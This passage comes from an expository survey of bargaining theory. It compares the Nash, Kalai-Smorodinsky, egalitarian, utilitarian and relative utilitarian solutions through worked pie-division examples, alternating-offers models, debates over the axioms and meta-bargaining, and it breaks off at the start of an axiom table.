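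The rule gives familiar answers in simpler cases. If a buyer and a seller value money linearly and can both profit from any price between 100 and 200 dollars, they settle on 150. In the Scheduling Game, the agents toss a coin to choose between Slot 1 and Slot 2. In Nash's own example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of only 56.

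### Who should concede?

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930 that the agent less willing to risk a conflict makes the next concession. Suppose agent 1 demands 0.8 of the pie and agent 2 offers it 0.4. If a conflict would leave both with nothing, agent 1 does better to hold out for 0.8 than to accept 0.4 as long as the chance of conflict is below 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Agent 2's utility is √0.6 if agent 1 gives way and √0.2 if it gives way itself, so its limit is 1 − √0.2/√0.6, or about 42%. Agent 2 therefore concedes, but it doesn't have to give agent 1 the full 0.8. If it offers a little more than 0.51, agent 1 has the lower limit and must concede next.

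Harsanyi (1956) showed in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* that Zeuthen's theory and Nash's lead to the same agreement. If agent 1 proposes x and agent 2 proposes y, their limits are 1 − u₁(y)/u₁(x) and 1 − u₂(x)/u₂(y), respectively. Agent 2 has the lower limit exactly when u₁(x)·u₂(x) is larger than u₁(y)·u₂(y). So the agent whose proposal has the smaller Nash product always concedes, and the concessions end at the outcome with the largest product.

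Zeuthen's rule doesn't always recommend what is best for the agent. In the example, agent 2 will risk up to a 42% chance of conflict. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that agent 1 will stand firm, it does better to hold out, even though the rule tells it to concede because agent 1's limit is higher. For conceding to be the better choice, the agent with the lower limit needs some further reason to expect the other to stand firm.

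Comparing risks helps explain what the product of two agents' utilities means. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) questions the usual interpretation and describes the problem in terms of the agents' preferences. In this version, an agreement has to survive objections. One agent objects if it would rather demand something else, at a given risk of no deal, than accept the agreement. The objection fails if the other agent would rather insist on the original agreement at the same risk than accept the demand.

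Agent 1 can successfully object to an even split of the pie. It would accept a 15% risk of no deal to demand 0.6, since its expected utility would be 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, which is more than 0.5. Agent 2 would rather give in than run the same risk to keep its half, since its expected utility is 0.63 if it gives in and 0.60 if it insists. When agent 1 has two thirds, no such objection succeeds. For example, agent 1 would accept a risk of at most about 17% to demand 0.8, while agent 2 would accept a risk of up to about 23% to resist. This version refers only to the agents' choices between such gambles, so Rubinstein and colleagues can extend the Nash solution to some agents who don't maximize expected utility.

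### Making the agents slightly unsure

In the demand game, every split of the pie is an equilibrium. Nash wanted to derive his solution from a model of negotiation as well as from axioms. In 1953 he did so by smoothing the game, so that claims totaling slightly less than 1 probably succeed and claims totaling slightly more probably fail.

Each agent now weighs a larger share against a larger risk of getting nothing. Raising either claim by 0.01 increases that risk by the same amount. But when both agents claim about half, the extra 0.01 raises agent 1's utility by 2% and agent 2's by only 1%. So if the added risk is just large enough to stop agent 1 from claiming more, agent 2 does better by claiming less. Both agents will keep their claims only when an extra 0.01 would raise their utilities by the same percentage, which happens when agent 1 claims twice as much as agent 2. As the uncertainty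 shrinks, the claims approach 2/3 and 1/3, the Nash solution.

This argument assumes that the agents are unsure how much they can claim in total and agree on the probabilities, but that in equilibrium each knows what the other will claim. In the earlier example, where both agents claimed 0.6 and got nothing, they knew the size of the pie exactly but guessed wrong about each other's claims. If very large claims are certain to fail, smoothing also does not remove the bad equilibrium in which both agents claim the whole pie.

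In Nakayama's (1988) *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, each agent assigns probabilities to what the other will do and makes a single choice that maximizes its own expected utility. If the agents form these beliefs according to three axioms, their choices lead to the Nash solution. Agents who form their beliefs in some other way can still claim too much.

### Taking turns

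Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model requires no uncertainty. It was the starting point for the work on bargaining over time that Osborne and Rubinstein present in *Bargaining and markets* (1990). One agent proposes a division. If the other refuses, it makes the next proposal, and they alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agreement by a discount factor d < 1.

Suppose first that both agents have linear utility. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any equilibrium, and m the least. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later. It therefore refuses any offer below dm and accepts any offer above dM. A proposer can get at most 1 − dm and at least 1 − dM, so

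M ≤ 1 − dm and m ≥ 1 − dM.

Subtracting gives M − m ≤ d(M − m). Since d is less than 1, this is possible only if M and m are equal. The proposer's share must then satisfy M = 1 − dM, which gives

M = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.526 of the pie and the responder gets 0.474. The responder accepts at once, because 0.526 one round later is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now. With d = 0.99, the first proposer gets only 0.5025, so the advantage of going first almost disappears.

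The model has a single equilibrium because it excludes empty threats, such as agent 2 announcing that it will refuse anything below 0.6. If agent 1 offers 0.48, agent 2 would lose by refusing, and agent 1 knows this. The model also leaves out private information, Wolitzky's leading explanation for costly delays.

Suppose agent 2 has its square-root utility again. On its turn, agent 1 proposes to keep x, and on its turn, agent 2 proposes to give agent 1 y. Each proposal leaves the responder just willing to accept, so y = dx and √(1 − x) = d√(1 − y). The solution is x = (1 + d)/(1 + d + d²).

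| Discount factor | Agent 1's share if it proposes first | Agent 1's share if agent 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.429 |
| 0.9 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.99 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

Both shares approach 2/3, the Nash solution. The reason is general. Since u₂(x) = d·u₂(y) and u₁(y) = d·u₁(x), we have

u₁(x)·u₂(x) = d·u₁(x)·u₂(y) = u₁(y)·u₂(y).

The two proposals always have the same Nash product, so they lie on either side of the outcome with the largest product. As d approaches 1, both proposals converge to that outcome.

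### Which disagreement point?

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proves this limit result for two versions of the game. In one, the agents want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other, because each refusal carries a small risk that the negotiations break down for good. In both, the agreement approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, but the utilities and the disagreement point have to match the reason for settling.

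If the agents are impatient, their utilities measure how much of the pie they would give up to avoid delay, and the disagreement point is what they get by disagreeing forever. In this case, an agent that is unwilling to wait gets a smaller share, and its attitude to gambles doesn't affect its share. If the agents fear a breakdown, their utilities measure their attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what they get after a breakdown.

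The difference can be large. Suppose a firm and a worker bargain over 100 dollars a day, and both have linear utility. They get nothing while they argue, but the worker could leave for another job that pays 40 dollars. If each refusal risks a breakdown that would send the worker to the other job, disagreement gives the worker 40 and the firm nothing. They split the remaining 60 equally, so the worker gets 70. If impatience is their only reason to agree, disagreement gives both of them nothing and the worker gets 50. The firm has no reason to believe a threat to leave, because the worker prefers 50 dollars to 40. The other job would change this outcome only if it paid more than 50.

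An agent that uses the Nash solution has to know what will happen if the talks fail and why both sides want them to succeed. Nash's 1953 theory complicates this by letting the agents choose the threats that determine the disagreement point.

### How much the procedure matters

Rubinstein's model treats the agents alike, since they take turns and have the same discount factor. If one agent is more patient, it gets more. Suppose both have linear utility, and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1% for agent 1 and by 2% for agent 2. Agent 1 then gets about two thirds of the pie, whoever proposes first.

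The order of offers can matter just as much. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures* (Mao, 2015) shows that any fixed order of proposers leads to a single equilibrium, but different orders lead to different divisions. If both agents are patient and have the same linear utility, and agent 1 makes two of every three offers, agent 1 gets about two thirds of the pie. If only agent 1 can make offers, it gets everything.

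We can describe such cases with a *weighted Nash solution*, which maximizes u₁ᵃ·u₂ᵇ for some positive a and b, with utilities measured from the disagreement point. If both agents have linear utility and a is twice b, the first agent gets two thirds of the pie and the second gets one third. The alternating-offers model therefore supports equal exponents only if the procedure gives neither side an advantage, and the model doesn't explain why agents would accept such a procedure. An agent that gains from making more offers will want to make more, so the agents may also have to bargain over the procedure.

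The single equilibrium can also disappear if the agents interact while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the agents play a game in each round without an agreement, which determines what they get in the meantime. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including ones in which fully informed, rational agents delay agreement. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs of that game, not on the discount factor. Some versions of the model still have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement.

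Commitments cause a more basic problem for the strategic argument. In Rubinstein's game, agent 1 can ignore agent 2's threat to refuse 0.48 because agent 2 would not want to carry it out. But if agent 2 has submitted a program that refuses such offers, or follows an updateless policy of refusing them, it will carry out the threat. If agent 1 can commit itself too, every split of the pie is again an equilibrium, just as in the demand game. So the model gives agents with strong powers of commitment little reason to expect the Nash solution. They could still choose it as a standard of fairness if they found its axioms convincing.

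### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most controversial axiom. The proof relies on it heavily to draw a conclusion about the real problem from a much larger set of imaginary agreements.

Suppose two agents with linear utility would divide a pie evenly, and then learn that agent 2 can't use more than half of it. The even split is still possible, so independence requires the rule to pick it again. Agent 2 now gets the most it can, while agent 1 gets only half of its maximum. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote William Thomson's question about such cases. If the loss of options is skewed against one agent, why shouldn't the compromise move against that agent as well? Luce and Raiffa (1957) and Roth (1979) made similar objections.

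Defenders of the axiom can reply that agent 2 wasn't going to get more than half anyway, so it has lost nothing it would have had. The alternating-offers model gives them some support, since patient agents make proposals close to the Nash solution and removing distant outcomes hardly affects what they do. Independence is therefore plausible as a claim about how such agents would bargain, but much weaker as a claim about fairness, because people may reasonably care how much each side could have hoped for.

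Nakada and Nakamura ask what remains if we weaken the independence axiom. They allow a rule to pick several outcomes from the same problem, and they object to a part of the axiom that earlier critics had mostly not challenged, which requires a rule to keep either all or none of its previous choices when new options appear. Suppose a rule accepts both an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total, because it can't rank them. If a new outcome becomes available that is better for everyone than the equal one, it would be sensible to drop the equal outcome and keep the unequal one, but independence forbids this.

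Nakada and Nakamura replace independence with two weaker conditions that allow this. They keep scale invariance, continuity, and a form of efficiency that rules out any outcome that could be improved for all agents at once. The rules that satisfy all these conditions are the *coarse Nash solutions*. Some of them are weighted Nash solutions, while the most permissive one accepts every outcome that the efficiency condition allows. If a coarse Nash solution also treats the agents alike, the outcomes it accepts always include the Nash solution.

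One such rule rejects an outcome only if another outcome is better for everyone or has a Nash product that is higher by more than a set percentage. With a margin of 10%, the rule accepts every division of the pie that gives agent 1 between about 49% and 82%. Even this small margin leaves a wide range, and two agents who both accept the rule can fail to agree if each insists on the division it likes best within that range.

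### A coin toss that no single agent would prefer

Peitler (2024) objects in *Rational Bargaining* that the Nash solution can rank a lottery above each of its possible outcomes. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two agents. Giving it to either agent for certain yields gains of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with a Nash product of 0. A coin toss yields expected gains of (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25. The Nash solution therefore selects the coin toss over giving the item to either agent for certain.

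No one who maximizes expected utility could have this preference. The utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the same point about treating the Nash solution as society's preference.

Peitler turns the objection into an axiom called *no benefit of randomization*. If a rule accepts an outcome when lotteries are impossible, it must still accept that outcome when lotteries become possible. The Nash solution violates this axiom in the Scheduling Game. Without lotteries, it accepts both Slot 1 and Slot 2, which tie with a product of 3. With lotteries, a coin toss between the slots has a product of 4, so the solution no longer accepts either slot on its own. Nash's original axioms don't conflict with Peitler's, because they apply only to feasible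 sets that already include lotteries. The conflict appears when we extend the Nash solution to problems without lotteries.

The natural reply is that a fair compromise between two agents need not be what any single agent would prefer. The coin toss gives each of them an equal chance, and Nash allowed that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains. Peitler acknowledges that some authors would rather abandon expected utility in group decisions than this kind of fairness.

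Peitler answers that the coin toss seems attractive partly for reasons that a theory of bargaining should set aside. People may care about the procedure, and feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over. A public toss is then a different and better outcome, so to set this preference aside we should imagine the arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. An arbitrator who is indifferent between the agents can also toss a coin to break the tie, which is consistent with expected utility. A coin toss would also protect the agents from a biased arbitrator, but the theory already assumes an unbiased one. Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one party in more than 94.5% of its cases. This is weak evidence about bargaining, because arbitrators often decide who is in the right, while the agents here have equal claims.

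The objection is strongest when one decision-maker acts for both agents. A machine that always tried to maximize the Nash product would toss the coin, but if agent 1 won, the product would be zero and the machine would toss again. It could avoid this by following the original agreement instead of recalculating the product, or by giving each agent's utility a fixed weight. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between the toss and its results, and could toss the coin once to break the tie. But the weights that lead to the Nash solution differ from one bargaining problem to another.

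The objection is much weaker when two agents bargain for themselves. Each would refuse to let the other have the item for certain, but both gain from the coin toss. They can agree to the toss without forming a joint preference, if they can bind themselves to accept the result.

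## The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions

Anyone who rejects Nash's independence axiom needs another condition in its place, because the remaining axioms allow many different rules. Among the main alternatives to Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, the egalitarian solution gives the agents equal gains, and the utilitarian solution maximizes their total. These solutions can select different outcomes, and the last two need information that we can't get from the agents' choices.

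### Equal fractions of the maximum

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their rule in 1975. Let Mᵢ be the most that agent i can get without leaving the other agent worse off than disagreement. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* picks the Pareto-optimal outcome at which

(u₁ − D₁)/(M₁ − D₁) = (u₂ − D₂)/(M₂ − D₂).

In the pie problem, each agent's maximum utility is 1, which it gets from the whole pie. The condition is therefore x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618, so each agent gets 61.8% of its maximum utility. Agent 2 gets 38.2% of the pie, compared with a third under the Nash solution.

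Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a *monotonicity* axiom. It requires that neither agent ends up with less when the feasible set grows but the disagreement point and both agents' maximums stay the same.

The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose two agents can reach (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0), along with lotteries between them and anything worse, and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution picks (0.7, 0.7), where the product of payoffs is 0.49. If (1, 0.6) also becomes possible, agent 2 can get more than before for any positive payoff to agent 1. But the Nash solution then picks (1, 0.6), where the product is 0.6, so agent 2's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents 0.7 before the change and about 0.714 after it.

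A short proof shows that no other rule satisfies monotonicity together with Nash's other three axioms. Scale invariance lets us set both disagreement utilities to 0 and both maximums to 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is (k, k) for some k. If the agents could reach only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and the lotteries between them, the problem would be symmetric and the rule would have to pick (k, k). The real feasible set contains this smaller one and has the same maximums, so monotonicity requires that both agents get at least k, and (k, k) is the only feasible outcome that gives them this.

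This rule also addresses Thomson's question about the agent who can't use more than half the pie. If both agents have linear utility, agent 1's maximum is 1 and agent 2's is 0.5, so agent 1 gets two thirds of the pie and agent 2 gets one third. Losing options leaves agent 2 with a worse compromise, as Thomson suggested it should. This is the strongest argument for the rule, but it also shows a drawback. Agent 2 loses a sixth of the pie because it can't have outcomes that it was never going to get. The agents therefore have a reason to argue about which extreme outcomes are possible, and agent 1 would gain by destroying agent 2's best options.

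Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, gives an example in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes more from one agent than it gives the other. The agents can reach (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0), so agent 2 can have its maximum while agent 1 gets half of its own. The Nash solution picks (0.5, 1), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks (2/3, 2/3). Agent 2 gives up a third of its maximum so that agent 1 can gain a sixth of its own. In Steinerberger's view, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores agent 2's advantage, while the Nash solution perhaps overemphasizes it. A rule due to Howard Raiffa falls in between, at about (0.6, 0.8). It starts from the disagreement point and moves in tiny steps, dividing the gains from each step in proportion to the most each agent could still gain.

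Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, questions whether monotonicity describes how agents bargain. The axiom assumes that agent 2's position improves when it can get more for every amount that agent 1 gets. Binmore says this is false in general and gives the models of Nash and Rubinstein as counterexamples. When (1, 0.6) becomes possible, agent 1 has much more to gain from a small concession by agent 2, and patient agents who take turns making offers would settle close to that outcome.

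In 1984 Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The agents compete for the right to propose a compromise. Each names the risk of breakdown that the other will run if it refuses the compromise and makes an ultimatum instead. The agent that names the lower risk makes the proposal. An agent facing a 38.2% risk can expect 61.8% of its maximum by demanding everything, so the proposal has to give it at least that much. In the pie problem, this leaves the proposer with 61.8% of its own maximum, so neither agent wants to outbid the other. Binmore finds the rules unnatural and asks who organized the game and what makes the agents obey.

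### Equal gains

The *egalitarian solution*, which Kalai characterized in 1977, gives both agents the largest equal gain over disagreement. In the pie problem, this again means x = √(1 − x), so agent 1 gets 0.618 of the pie. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions coincide here only because both agents value the whole pie at 1.

The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, which drops the requirement that the agents' maximums stay the same. If the feasible set grows in any way and the disagreement point doesn't change, neither agent may lose. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates this condition. If agent 2 learns that it can use the whole pie, every old division remains possible, but agent 1's share falls from two thirds to a half. The egalitarian solution gives each agent half the pie in both cases, so neither has a reason to obstruct new opportunities.

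Strong monotonicity, symmetry and Pareto optimality together lead to equal gains. Suppose both disagreement utilities are zero and the largest equal gain the agents can reach is e. If they could reach only outcomes in which neither gains more than e, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to give each agent e. Under strong monotonicity, adding the other feasible outcomes cannot reduce either agent's gain. If the frontier slopes downward at (e, e), every other feasible outcome gives at least one agent less than e, so the rule must still pick (e, e).

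The egalitarian solution also doesn't depend on whether the agents bargain all at once or in stages. Suppose they agree on (0.7, 0.7) before (1, 0.6) becomes possible, and then treat this agreement as the disagreement point for further talks. The egalitarian solution then gives each agent about 0.714, the same as if they had waited. The Nash solution gives (0.725, 0.71) in stages but (1, 0.6) if they wait, so agents who use it would also disagree about whether to bargain in stages or wait.

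Requiring equal gains can be wasteful. If agent 1 can gain at most 1 and the agents can reach (1, 2), the egalitarian solution picks (1, 1), although agent 2 could gain another unit without making agent 1 worse off. Nash's Pareto axiom permits this, because it rules out an outcome only if another feasible outcome is better for both agents. The main difficulty, however, is knowing when two gains are equal.

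### The largest total

The *utilitarian solution* maximizes u₁ + u₂. In the pie problem, the sum is x + √(1 − x). Its derivative, 1 − 1/(2√(1 − x)), is zero at x = 0.75, where both agents have the same marginal utility for pie. Agent 1 therefore gets three quarters of the pie, and the utilities are 0.75 and 0.5.

This rule assumes that a group should choose among lotteries as consistently as a single agent who maximizes expected utility. Peitler and Schlag start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which shows that a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets this condition and respects their unanimous preferences. The weights are equal if we can compare the agents' utilities and want to count them equally.

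This consistency is the strongest argument for the utilitarian solution, especially when one machine acts for both agents. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions lack it because, like the Nash solution, they rank tossing a coin for an indivisible item above giving the item to either agent for certain.

However, the sum ignores how the utilities are distributed and what the agents would get without a deal. If a buyer and a seller value money linearly, every price between 100 and 200 dollars gives the same total gain, so the rule doesn't help them choose one. If disagreement would leave agent 1 with 0.8 of the pie and waste the rest, the utilitarian solution would still give it 0.75, so agent 1 would refuse.

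Binmore describes a version of Rubinstein's game that does lead to a utilitarian outcome. Suppose each unit of delay costs the agents fixed amounts of utility, c₁ and c₂, instead of shrinking the value of an agreement by a percentage. If the frontier is curved and offers follow one another quickly, the agents approach the outcome that maximizes

u₁/c₁ + u₂/c₂.

This is because each proposal makes the responder just willing to accept. Per unit of delay, agent 1 therefore gets c₁ more and agent 2 gets c₂ less when agent 1 proposes than when agent 2 does. The frontier between the two proposals must then have slope −c₂/c₁, which is the slope at the outcome with the largest weighted sum. If both agents lose the same utility per unit of delay, agent 1 gets 0.75 of the pie.

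In this game, however, endless disagreement is infinitely bad. Binmore calls the utilitarian solution a "hopeless misfit" for agents who can stop bargaining and keep what they already have.

### Doubling one agent's utilities

Now double all of agent 2's utilities, which leaves its choices unchanged. It then values its share at 2√(1 − x).

Doubling agent 2's utility doesn't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because agent 2's maximum doubles too. The egalitarian solution now requires x = 2√(1 − x), so x ≈ 0.828. Under the utilitarian solution, agent 1 gets nothing, because each small piece of the pie now adds at least as much to total utility if agent 2 gets it.

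| Solution | Agent 1's share of the pie | Agent 1's share after doubling agent 2's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian | 0.75 | 0 |

If the doubling is only a change of units, there is no reason to move any pie. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions make sense only if the numbers also measure how much one agent gains compared with the other, which philosophers and economists call an *interpersonal comparison of utility*. Suppose the doubling means that agent 2 really does gain twice as much from each slice. The egalitarian solution then gives agent 2 less pie, because it needs less to gain as much as agent 1. The utilitarian solution gives agent 2 more, because it gains more from the pie. Binmore illustrates the same choice with two people sharing martinis. If Adam likes them much more than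 Eve does, perhaps Eve should have more to make up for it, or perhaps Adam should have them all.

The utilitarian reading also leads to a familiar objection. Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Maximizing total utility would require everyone else to give up everything for them. Agent 2 is a mild example of a utility monster after the doubling.

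An agent's choices can't show which reading is right, because they are the same before and after the doubling. Giving both agents a utility of 0 in a terrible state and 1 in a wonderful one doesn't help. As Binmore points out, the choice of the two states is arbitrary, so this scaling doesn't show that both agents gain equally by moving from one to the other. Someone who says that the numbers measure need or desert instead needs a theory of how to measure those.

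The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions avoid this problem because they don't require comparing one agent's utility with another's. That makes them easier to apply when agents have very different goals, but weakens them as standards of fairness. For example, it isn't obvious why giving each agent 61.8% of its maximum is fair if one agent's maximum is a small convenience and the other's is a matter of survival. Binmore argues that ethical decisions require such comparisons, and uses the Nash solution only to predict what self-interested bargainers would agree on.

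### What normalizing utilities can fix

A natural remedy is to measure both agents on the same scale before adding. *Relative utilitarianism* assigns 0 to each agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best, then maximizes the sum. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag consider only outcomes that are at least as good as disagreement for both agents and maximize

(u₁ − D₁)/(M₁ − D₁) + (u₂ − D₂)/(M₂ − D₂).

This restores scale invariance, so agent 1 gets 0.75 of the pie whether or not we double agent 2's utilities. On a graph of these normalized utilities, we can draw a rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner on the frontier. The Nash solution gives the rectangle the largest area, relative utilitarianism gives it the largest perimeter, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes it a square.

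Peitler and Schlag prefer relative utilitarianism for an arbitrator because, for a fixed set of possible outcomes, it ranks those outcomes and all lotteries over them as an expected-utility maximizer would. But the ranking can change when the set changes. If agent 2 can't use more than 36% of the pie, its maximum utility is 0.6, and agent 1's share falls from 0.75 to 0.64, although the original division is still possible. Agent 2 therefore gains from having fewer options, and the rule violates Nash's independence axiom.

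Normalizing also doesn't measure how much each agent has at stake. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example by David Pearce in which four children each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child dies under the first option and lives under the second. If these are the only outcomes we consider, each child's utilities run from 0 to 1, so one extra toy for a healthy child counts as much as the fifth child's life, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. To avoid this, we can normalize against everything that could happen in such a setting, including outcomes in which each of the other children dies. One extra toy then counts for almost nothing. Peitler and Schlag offer this as a second version of the rule, which they recommend for public policy. With this version, the result depends on which unavailable outcomes we include, and two bargainers may disagree about that.

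Relative utilitarianism can also produce very unequal outcomes. In another of Steinerberger's examples, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to a point where agent 1 gets its maximum of 1 and agent 2 gets a tiny amount, say 0.01. The sum is highest at that point, at 1.01, so relative utilitarianism chooses it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each agent about half of its maximum.

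Some ways of normalizing don't guarantee individual rationality. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies compromise between agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate. He considers scaling each agent's utility function to have the same variance, but prefers a bargaining solution because maximizing a sum of normalized utilities can leave agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. Peitler and Schlag's version excludes such outcomes. If agent 1 would have 0.8 of the pie without a deal, the rule divides only the remaining 0.2, and agent 1 ends up with 0.95.

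*Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) also puts two agents' preferences on a common numerical scale, and adds a procedure that leads self-interested agents to the resulting compromise. The agents take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. Such a procedure can make a rule workable, but agents who would do better under another scale still need a reason to accept this one.

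### Gauthier's equal concessions

Gauthier, who held that rational agents keep fair agreements, also tried to say which agreements are fair. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he describes bargaining in two stages. Each agent claims the most it could get without leaving the other below its starting point, and then the agents make concessions. An agent's *relative concession* is

(claim − outcome)/(claim − starting point).

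The principle of *minimax relative concession* picks the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

Both agents start by claiming the whole pie. Under the Nash solution, agent 1 would concede 33% of its claim and agent 2 42%, measured in utility. Moving some pie to agent 2 reduces the larger concession until both agents concede 38.2%, at x = 0.618. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because both agents keep the same share of their largest possible gain, 61.8%. With two agents, minimizing the larger concession always gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On the frontier, one agent's concession can shrink only if the other's grows, so the larger concession is smallest when the two are equal.

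With three agents, equal fractions and Gauthier's principle can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether agent 1 or agent 2 gets 1 and the other gets 0, while agent 3 gets 1 either way. Requiring equal fractions would reduce agent 3's payoff to 0.5 without benefiting anyone. Gauthier's principle allows agent 3 to get 1, because the largest concession is still 0.5.

Gauthier defended the principle on the grounds that the bargainers are equally rational. Each wants to concede as little as possible, so none can expect another to make a concession that it would not make itself in a similar position. If one agent has to concede 42% and the other only 33%, the first can object that it is giving up more than an equally rational agent.

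Binmore answers that Gauthier uses the word "concession" in two senses. In the claim that each agent wants to minimize its concession, the word means the fraction defined above. But to claim that rational agents make similar concessions, Gauthier needs the fraction to measure how similar their situations are, and he gives no reason why it should. Zeuthen's rule also compares the concessions of two rational agents, but it measures them differently and leads to the Nash solution.

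Binmore also doubts that the opening claims matter. Fully informed agents already know the most that each could claim, so announcing it gives them no new information. If they then make simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers, they are playing the demand game, and the earlier claims do not affect which offers are compatible. These are convincing objections to the view that rationality alone requires minimax relative concession. Two agents could still adopt it because they think it fair, but agent 1 can rationally prefer the Nash solution, which would give it 0.667.

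### Bargaining over the rule

Agents who favour different rules might also try to settle that disagreement by bargaining. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) analyzed a procedure for doing so. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012) credit him with the first model of bargainers who hold different ideas of fairness.

1. Each agent names a bargaining solution.
2. Each agent demands what its solution would give it in the original problem.
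3. The agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded.
4. They apply the same two solutions to the outcomes that remain, make new demands, and continue in this way.

Suppose agent 1 names the Nash solution and agent 2 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each choosing the rule that gives it more of the pie. Their demands, as shares of the pie, change as follows.

| Round | Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 demands | Total |
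|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.382 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.356 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.344 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.339 | 1.005 |

After the first round, discarding outcomes has lowered agent 1's maximum utility by 33% and agent 2's by 38%. Because agent 2's maximum has fallen by a larger proportion, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it less. Agent 1's demand stays the same by independence, since the Nash outcome is still available. Agent 2's demands approach one third over further rounds, so the agents end up at the Nash solution.

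In this example, an agent that names the Nash solution gets its Nash payoff whether the other agent names the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If both name the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, agent 1 gets 0.618 and can raise its share to 0.667 by switching to the Nash solution. Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Other choices may also be equilibria in particular problems. For example, if two agents with linear utility divide a pie, every symmetric, Pareto-optimal rule gives each of them half, so neither gains by switching between such rules.

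The result depends on which rules the agents may name. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* allows only those that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and *risk sensitivity*, which requires that an agent not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, and risk sensitivity excludes relative utilitarianism. In the example where relative utilitarianism gives agent 1 its maximum of 1, replacing agent 2's utilities with their square roots makes agent 2 more risk-averse and lowers agent 1's payoff to about 0.76. Trockel's (2002) *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* uses a different procedure that allows any bargaining solution and any number of agents, and it still supports the Nash solution.

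The more serious weakness is that the agents also have to accept the procedure and keep to the rules they named. The procedure discards the outcomes above each demand, and independence requires a rule to ignore that kind of change. Someone who favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution thinks that agents' maximums should count, so they have good reason to reject a procedure that keeps lowering them. The procedure may also waste some of the pie. If agent 1 generously names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and agent 2 names the Nash solution, together they demand only 95% of it. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can fail to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and modified it to give the same conclusion with better properties.

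Other procedures favour other rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) presents one for which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), each round raises the disagreement point instead of discarding the best outcomes, until the agents reach the frontier. In a simple version, each agent's new disagreement payoff is the smaller of the payoffs that the two rules would give it. If agent 1 names the Nash solution and agent 2 names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, agent 1 ends up with about 0.64 of the pie, roughly halfway between what the two solutions would give it. So agents who can't agree on a rule may have the same disagreement when they choose a procedure.

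### Which solution satisfies which axiom

The table below uses Pareto optimality in Nash's sense. A rule that allows ties counts as satisfying symmetry if its choices include the equal outcome in every symmetric problem. Relative utilitarianism refers to Peitler and Schlag's version for bargaining.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
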